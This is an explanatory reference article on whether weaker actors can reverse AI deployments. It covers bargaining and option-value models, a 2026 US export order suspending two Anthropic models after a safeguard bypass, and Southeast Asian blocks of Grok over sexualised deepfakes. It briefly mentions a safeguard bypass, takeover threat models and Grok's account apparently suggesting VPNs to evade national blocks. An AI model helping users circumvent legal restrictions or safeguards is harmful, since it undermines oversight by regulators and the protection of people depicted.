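# Can weaker actors undo AI deployment decisions made by stronger ones?

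## What it means to undo an AI deployment

An AI deployment begins when someone puts an AI system to work outside the laboratory. For example, a company may open a chatbot to the public, an army may install a model on its networks, or a government may sign a contract for a data centre. Deployments can end when developers retire old models, contracts run out or regulators ban products. *Reversal* here means only ending or withdrawing a deployment, contract, release or rule that someone else decided on. Retiring a model therefore counts as a reversal if a regulator forces the developer to do it, but not if the developer chooses to.

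How hard it is to reverse a deployment depends partly on the technology and partly on who attempts it. A developer can switch off a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in minutes if the model runs on the developer's own servers. A government with authority over the developer can have it switched off too, as the United States did with two models of the American company Anthropic in June 2026. A regulator in a small foreign country cannot switch off the same model, but it can ask the developer to do so, threaten a fine, or try to keep its own residents from reaching the service.

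### Access, copies, buildings and dependence

Switching a model off ends access to it, and access is only one of the things a deployment creates.

A *hosted model* runs on servers owned by its developer or a partner such as a cloud company. Users send it requests over the internet and never hold a copy of the model. Whoever controls the servers can cut off everyone, one country or one account. The server is a *chokepoint*, a point that one party controls and a deployment must pass through. App stores and chip licences are also chokepoints. A government that does not control the server has to use a chokepoint in its own country, usually its internet providers, and determined users can often get round their blocks.

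A model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in ordinary files. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. Its developer cannot shut down downloaded copies, and taking down the official download page leaves them working. Companies often host open-weight models too, so a regulator may close the hosted service while the same model keeps running on thousands of private machines.

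A deployment also includes buildings, chips, power lines and the contracts that pay for them. A new government that dislikes its predecessor's computing deal may have inherited a *take-or-pay contract*, under which the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it, so cancelling the deployment would save little money.

People's dependence is the least visible of the four. It shows up as *switching cost*, the time, money and lost work involved in moving from one system to another. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) models how this dependence builds up. In the model, organisations choose a system for each task by its quality relative to its cost, plus a bonus for how well it fits what they have already installed. Each round of use improves the fit, which attracts more tasks, and work ends up concentrated in one system that needs only to be good enough.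 The paper deduces this from assumptions and has no data to support it. It seems safe to assume that fit improves with use for most software, but a regulator would want to know how fast, and the model doesn't address that.

Shu and Wei also define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. This is more useful than a yes-or-no definition. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far effects would fade if we stopped sustaining them and how far we could reverse them if we tried. Shu and Wei's definition doesn't specify who bears the cost, and the post's doesn't specify who "we" are. This matters because a foreign regulator can be unable to bear a cost that a developer would hardly notice.

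### Four tests, and strength as a relation

Four questions apply to every attempted reversal:

- **Decision:** could the actor decide on the reversal, by its own authority or with its own means?
- **Compliance:** did the other side do what the decision required?
- **Effect:** did the use or the harm stop?
- **Durability:** did the result last?

An attempt can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a chatbot from its country. The law clearly gives the regulator that power, and the company complies by closing its local service. But residents switch to an open-weight copy with the same abilities, so the order has little effect, and a new minister lifts it a year later. The attempt would look like a success if judged only by the order and the company's response.

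The effect test does not distinguish between stopping a harm and repairing it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs in one direction, then identifies two more useful meanings. In environmental economics, irreversibility is a loss of flexibility, which it makes sense to pay something to avoid. In environmental ethics, it is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species, for which money is the wrong kind of replacement. A deployment can do this second kind of damage to a person's reputation or privacy, and shutting it down later does not repair that damage.

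A *weaker actor* is a party that cannot impose its choice on the decision-maker by its own authority or resources. Weakness here is relative, so the same party can be stronger in one dispute and weaker in another. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that Beijing broke up large technology companies at home between 2020 and 2023, splitting Alibaba into six entities and accepting a fall of trillions of dollars in share values. The Chinese state was overwhelmingly the stronger party in that dispute. The same essay describes American export controls that limit China's access to high-performance chips. China is the weaker actor in that dispute because it cannot issue itself an American licence.

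Some parties are on the weak side more often than others. Just Security's essay calls smaller jurisdictions rule-takers, and argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites a United Nations advisory body's count of membership in prominent international efforts to govern AI, in which the seven G7 countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred states belonged to none. The count covers only membership, and a state that belongs to none of these efforts can still block a website. Whether the block achieves anything depends on what the other side stands to lose.

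### A simple bargaining model

The following model is this reference's own, with invented numbers. A state blocks a hosted model and demands a change. The developer gives in when

*monthly loss in that market × months it expects the block to last > cost of complying.*

The state, for its part, holds out only while

*its own lost benefits + any retaliation < harm avoided.*

Suppose the developer earns $1 billion a month worldwide, and the change would cost it $300 million in engineering and lost business. The developer expects a block to last six months. A foreign government friendly to the developer retaliates with tariffs that cost the blocking state $10 million a month.

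| | Market worth 2% of revenue | Market worth 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss per month | $20 million | $200 million |
| Loss over six months | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of complying | $300 million | $300 million |
| Developer's best choice | Wait | Comply |
| Length of block at which complying pays | Over 15 months | Over 1.5 months |
| State's lost benefits per month | $12 million | $120 million |
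| Retaliation per month | $10 million | $10 million |
| Harm avoided per month | $20 million | $200 million |
| Can the state hold out? | No (22 against 20) | Yes (130 against 200) |

The small state loses because it would have to keep the block up for more than 15 months, and retaliation makes each of those months cost the state more than it gains. Without retaliation, the state can hold out, at a cost of 12 against a benefit of 20, but the developer still has to believe that it will. The two inequalities are connected because the developer estimates how long a block will last from what it costs the state.

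The cost of complying also matters, and it varies enormously with what the state demands. If a $5 million filter for users in one country would satisfy a small state, a one-month block is enough to make complying worthwhile. Small states are therefore likely to win cheap, local concessions fairly often and to fail when they ask a developer to change a product for the whole world. Small states can also act together. If five markets worth 2% each block the product, the developer loses $100 million a month, and if one change would satisfy all five, complying pays for itself after three months.

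The same calculation applies to users who threaten to leave a service, with their switching cost in place of the state's lost benefits. It does not work for an open-weight model that a developer gives away, because the developer may earn nothing in the country that objects and cannot recall the copies even if it wants to comply. The calculation also leaves out factors that matter in practice, including pride, elections and a developer's fear that one concession will invite many more demands. In principle that fear belongs in the cost of complying, but it would be very hard to quantify.

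### Collingridge's dilemma

The numbers in such a bargain change over time. In a chatbot's first month, few people rely on it, so blocking it would cause the state almost no disruption, but the state also has little evidence of harm. Two years later, the state may have plenty of evidence, but blocking the chatbot may also disrupt schools, hospitals and ministries that use it every day.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) summarizes his argument that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing that they exist or are coming and being able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly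 and slow". For example, in 1908 it would have been simple to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or urban smog. Later everyone could see the effects, but changing the car also meant changing many of the technologies that had grown up around it, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless and favoured decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision *corrigible* if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then repair the damage at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he used to identify technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A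 large data centre has all four, while a hosted chatbot has hardly any for the party that can switch it off.

The chatbot creates a problem earlier in the timeline. Shu and Wei argue that the need for physical plants, specialised staff and supply chains used to limit how quickly a new capability came into wide use. AI removes much of this friction, they argue, because software spreads and fits into existing work at low marginal cost. If they are right, the period in which a deployment is easy to control gets shorter, but gathering evidence of harm may take as long as before.

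Collingridge's critics make some strong points. Croy points out that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. He also argues that most technologies fall somewhere between too early to know and too late to act, where partial prediction is possible. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* goes further and argues from the historical record that the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds. Industrial democracies cleaned up cars after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, because pollution from a new machine follows familiar physics and chemistry. Civil aviation became very safe because its designers built precaution into equipment and training.

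That record is less reassuring for AI, and even less so for weak actors. The article lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the risks that societies have managed badly, and general-purpose models fit that description. The successes it describes are mostly those of rich states regulating companies on their own territory. It also says that control takes legal authority, administrative capacity, technical competence and political support. A small state may understand a harm well but have none of these where the servers are. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted affected outsiders to have a say in decisions about technology but gave no guidance on how they could exert influence against more powerful parties.

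### The price of keeping an option open

Economists reached a related conclusion. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, argued that when a choice cannot be undone and more information is on its way, waiting has a value of its own. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this value, which is usually called *quasi-option value*, or simply option value.

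The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, but keeping the forest for now lets the owner decide later, after learning whether it holds something valuable, such as useful genetic material. In the OECD's example, an owner who keeps the forest throughout gets 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits and then clears gets 140. For illustration, we can also assume that the two findings are equally likely and that clearing at once is worth 200, though these two figures are not the OECD's.

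An owner who must decide today will clear the forest, because clearing is worth 200 and keeping it for good is worth 190 (half of 320 plus half of 60). An owner who can wait will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which is worth 230 (half of 320 plus half of 140). The option value is 30, the difference between 230 and the 200 from the best immediate commitment. It does not depend on the owner being cautious, and comes entirely from being able to act on what the owner learns.

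Releasing a model's weights follows the same pattern. A developer that starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later, but once it publishes them, it cannot go back to being the only host. Other ways to keep the option of reversing a decision include signing a short contract instead of a long one, running the old system alongside the new one, and adding a *sunset clause*, which ends a law or permission on a set date unless it is renewed. Sunstein argues more generally that regulators who face an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to pay something for the ability to prevent it later.

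How much they should give up is less clear. The theorem holds for all-or-nothing choices like the forest, but it does not generally hold when the decision-maker can choose any amount and benefits are not proportional to it. Waiting may also do permanent damage. The OECD's example is climate change, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A comparable case for AI would be a hospital that goes without a useful diagnostic tool while its regulator gathers evidence. There are few measurements. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

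Applying the idea to AI raises a larger difficulty. The forest has one owner, who makes the decision, bears the loss and collects the value of waiting. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its own option to withdraw the model and everyone else's, including that of governments that might later have wanted it withdrawn. The developer has no particular reason to count their loss. A small state can use option value to work out what it has lost, and perhaps roughly how much, but not to make the developer wait.

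### Could AI make power itself hard to reverse?

A more recent argument holds that AI could change the parties' relative strength, treated so far as fixed, and then lock in the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the claim that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a separate danger from AI systems escaping human control. It warns of an "extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power".

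Part of the argument is that laws, elections and negotiations move at human speed, and faster technology does not speed them up much. The paper gives the example of a twentieth century run at ten times its actual speed, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This weakens Collingridge's remedy in particular, because corrigible decisions help only people who have time to notice a mistake and correct it before they face the next decision.

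In the bargaining model, the same result could come about in a second way. A weaker actor has leverage because the stronger one wants something from it, such as customers, skilled workers, land or electricity. If AI let the developer produce most of what it needs without them, its monthly loss from any one block would fall towards zero, and the weaker actor could not make up for that by being patient. Meanwhile, a state that had come to depend on the developer's systems would lose more from blocking them.

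Both routes rest on conditions that may not hold. If several rival companies and countries keep roughly equal systems, a state that loses one supplier can turn to another, and the cost of switching limits what any supplier can do to it. Chips, power stations and factories also take time to build, and each depends on suppliers that can refuse. The paper's proposals target these conditions. It recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It adds that some measures, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins. The parties that would have to sign such agreements are mostly those that are already strong, and they would be giving up an advantage whose size they do not yet know.

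## The United States switches off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer in the world within hours and without going to court. Conditions were nearly ideal for a fast reversal because Anthropic was an American company subject to American criminal law, both models were hosted, and the public had been using one of them for only three days.

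### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both are versions of the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the version for the general public, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing.

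Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This requirement covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

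Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The firm represented a customer that sued the government over the order, so it is not neutral, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

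### How dangerous was the flaw?

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

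The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a last resort. He said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

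Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It called the order disproportionate for a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. The company said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

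Anthropic was judging its own product, though it had some outside support. Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when asked who had done the analysis. Anthropic says the same centre tested both Fable's original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the centre changed its mind or officials thought strong safeguards were still not enough.

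The second possibility isn't absurd. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a bypass that went further could have given the public Mythos's abilities, and nobody could be sure within a few days how far this one went. Commerce could restore a hosted model later, but it could not undo a cyberattack. Option value is therefore a reason for a short shutdown, but as Anthropic complained, it would be a reason to shut down almost any powerful new model.

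### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on export control law, which mostly governs goods, software and technical information leaving the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company a private letter telling it that it needs a licence for particular transactions. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. BIS had already sent them to chip companies, including Nvidia in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that this order was unprecedented in its breadth, though the tool was familiar.

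The order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff in America because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence use a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

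It is also unclear whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export. A user in Toronto sends a question to a server and gets an answer back, but the weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has.

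Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. Access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

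Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop something such as a cyberweapon. That might justify controlling some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls the order's backing novel and uncertain.

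### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic complied and negotiated. After two weeks of talks, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list held over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Axios, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

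Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to get there. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
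- prompt reports of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard

Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of this was new, but the conditions attached to it certainly were. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

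Critics suspected from the start that security was a pretext for political pressure. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order and said it vindicated his department's decision to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the Cato Institute argued that a consistent policy would have covered many more models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility from the administration could have interfered with the sale.

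This evidence is suggestive, but the Amazon report was real. Two weeks later the government also restricted a release by OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel. Some officials may have been worried about hacking, and others may have enjoyed punishing Anthropic. Whatever the motive, the order gave the government leverage, and Anthropic accepted obligations that went well beyond fixing one flaw.

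### How complete was Washington's reversal?

On the first test, *decision*, Washington could act alone and quickly. Kessler said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Its doubtful legal basis made no practical difference in June, because Anthropic would have risked prosecution by ignoring the letter while waiting for a judge. Unlike the blocking states in the bargaining model, Commerce could cut Anthropic off from every foreign market at once and, because of the nationality problem, from the American market too.

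*Compliance* was more than complete, since Anthropic also cut off the Americans whom the order did not cover.

The shutdown's effect on use was also total, because both models were hosted, but its effect on harm is much less certain. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. These included some of its own older and weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, which does not need an American licence to serve Chinese users. If Anthropic's tests were right, the shutdown did little to keep those particular abilities from a foreign intelligence service. It did cut off access to the stronger abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic says no other model matches, but defenders lost them too. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

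The shutdown lasted 18 days, by Spencer Fane's count, until the US government chose to end it. Commerce showed no sign of wanting to keep the models off permanently, so the shutdown's end should not count as a failure of *durability*. Commerce's influence over Anthropic also outlasted the order. On the day the controls ended, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign organisations could have Mythos.

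### Who could undo the order?

For 18 days the roles were reversed. Commerce had made a decision, and Anthropic, its customers and foreign governments wanted it withdrawn.

Anthropic was the only one of them with something to offer the government. It could build a new safeguard, give early access to its next models and explain the technical evidence to the officials who would decide whether to lift the order. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in these talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases. Anthropic got its models back, though with a stricter filter on Fable, so it passed the tests of compliance and effect. It passes the durability test only while Commerce is satisfied with its behaviour.

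Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Fable had been on the market for only three days when access ended, so Legion may have overstated its reliance on the model. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records, and the court never ruled on it. Lawsuits are generally a weak remedy for short orders because a government can withdraw the order before a judge rules on the merits and still issue another later.

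Members of Congress had little more success. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they questioned Lutnick on 18 June about the new use of his powers, but the letter could not suspend the order.

Foreign governments protested. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned on 15 June that cutting off foreign access to services was becoming normal. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said it would be hard to find a more trusted partner than Europe (Euronews, 2026). Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to such models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

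They could complain in person, because the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week, and Donald Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both attended. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

No public evidence shows that this changed the outcome. The first organisations to get Mythos back were all American, and nine days after the leaders discussed AI at Evian, Fable was still off for everyone. In his letters, Lutnick justified both steps by citing Anthropic's safeguards and promises. Foreign anger may have helped indirectly. Rozenshtein thought that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry, and foreign customers are part of that industry's market. But Washington would have had that reason to settle quickly even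 without a protest, and the allies do not seem to have threatened to withhold anything it valued. The allies fail the first test because they could not reverse the decision themselves. They got the result they wanted, but there is little reason to credit them with it.

Firms and ordinary users could only switch to something else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that used the two models, check their contracts, data rules and validation procedures, and then reroute the tools, perhaps to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Fable was so new that switching was probably easy for most of them. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would have done far more damage. A model already downloaded to a company's own machines would have kept working, but rebuilding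 a business around one takes longer than 18 days. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that many politicians called for national AI systems after the shutdown, but those also take longer than 18 days to build.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 before release

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI introduced its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the release was also limited to the United States. OpenAI had shown officials the models in advance and limited the launch at their request. Commerce had issued no export order this time.

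Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Lutnick and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release two days earlier. OpenAI treated the arrangement as voluntary and expected a broad release within weeks. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

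Strictly speaking, this was not a reversal, since OpenAI had not yet released anything. The result was similar, because foreign users were still without the model, but it was easier for Washington to achieve. No customers lost a service they were using or had grounds to sue over its withdrawal, and foreign governments had no sudden shutdown to protest.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly says that it does not create mandatory licensing. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who argued that the country now had an informal licensing regime anyway, with no consistent rules. Kessler came close to agreeing at the House hearing in July. When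 a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the June scheme.

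## Three Southeast Asian governments block Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, an American chatbot that people were using to make sexual images of real women and children. The US Commerce Department could force Anthropic to shut down its models, but these three governments had no such power over Grok's developer. They could order their own internet providers to cut off access, then bargain over the terms for restoring it. All three lifted their blocks by about 1 February in exchange for promises from the developer, which later checks suggest it only partly kept.

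### What Grok was producing

Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok, which people can use through an app, a website or Musk's social network, X. On X, a user can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appears in the same public thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that abusers previously had to find a special tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it elsewhere. With Grok they could do all of this in one post.

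xAI opened image editing to all users in December 2025. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model and arrived at just over 3 million images of men, women and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group's figure covers only 11 days and includes about 23,000 images of children. Not every sexualised image is non-consensual, since some users may have altered pictures of themselves, but the scale of the abuse was clearly enormous.

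### The orders and their legal basis

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, began by sending X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded effective safeguards. According to SoyaCincau's *MCMC Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026), X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which the MCMC thought did not address risks from the tool's design. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still generated images for non-subscribers.

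Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of digital supervision at its communications ministry, said Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic content made from photographs of Indonesian residents (Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation covering private operators of online services. ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, describes it as giving the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. The ministry also summoned X to explain how it would prevent further misuse.

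Malaysia followed on 11 January. It cited Section 233 of its Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which bans obscene and offensive content online, and said the block was temporary while legal and regulatory processes continued. The MCMC, Malaysia's communications regulator, also announced legal action against X and xAI. It argued, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama, that the companies could be liable for images their users had requested because they controlled Grok's design and moderation.

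On 16 January, the Philippine government asked for a block on Grok, and its telecommunications regulator carried it out within 24 hours, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, an article in the student newspaper FEU Advocate, reports that officials based the order on the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009. That act was an odd choice because many of the images showed adults and a newer law had replaced it in 2022.

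All three governments could block Grok on their own authority, so they pass the first test on access. But their real goal was for Grok to stop producing these images, and only xAI could decide that.

### How a national block works, and how it leaks

A government usually blocks a website by sending its internet providers a list of names or addresses to cut off. The cheapest method uses the domain name system, or DNS, which translates a website's name into the numerical address of its server. The provider's DNS servers return either no address for the blocked name or a false one. Users can get round this in about a minute by setting their phone or computer to use a foreign DNS service.

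Providers can also block traffic to the server's numerical address, though this cuts off any unrelated websites at the same address. A third method is to cut off a connection when the site's name appears in it, since browsers often send the name unencrypted when they connect. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round all three methods. It encrypts the user's traffic and sends it to a server in another country, which then contacts the blocked site, so the provider at home sees only a connection to the VPN. A government can block VPNs too, but many businesses depend on them.

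Grok was harder to block than an ordinary website because it was also part of X. Traffic to X is encrypted, so an internet provider can tell that a customer is using X but not whether they are asking Grok for a picture. To cut Grok off completely, the governments would have had to block all of X or persuade X to switch Grok off for local users.

Grok stayed reachable in both Indonesia and Malaysia. *Grok blocked* (2026), from the Indonesia newsletter Nusantara Notes, describes using Grok inside X two days after the Indonesian order. Fortune's *Indonesia, Malaysia temporarily block Grok* (2026) reports that Grok's account on X posted an apology for the inconvenience of the two blocks and suggested trying a VPN. It is unclear how many people took this advice, because nobody seems to have published figures for Grok's use in either country before and during the blocks. The blocks probably put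 off some casual users of the app and website but had much less effect on X, where the images were spreading.

Even a perfect national block would have left much of the harm in place, because it only stops people inside the country from making requests. The Indonesian government wanted to protect the people in the photographs, but a man in Texas could still ask Grok to digitally undress a woman in Jakarta and post the result on X, where her colleagues could see it.

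### The terms on which access returned

The Philippines restored access first, on 21 January. Renato Paraiso, a senior official at its cybercrime agency, told Manila Bulletin that Grok's operators had promised to stop allowing "any content manipulation". That promise went much further than anything X had announced publicly, so he may have misunderstood or simplified the offer. He also said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied.

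Malaysian officials met X's representatives on the same day, and the MCMC lifted its block two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026). X had told the MCMC that the required safeguards were in place. Bernama (2026) reports that the MCMC acted on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and would continue to monitor Grok.

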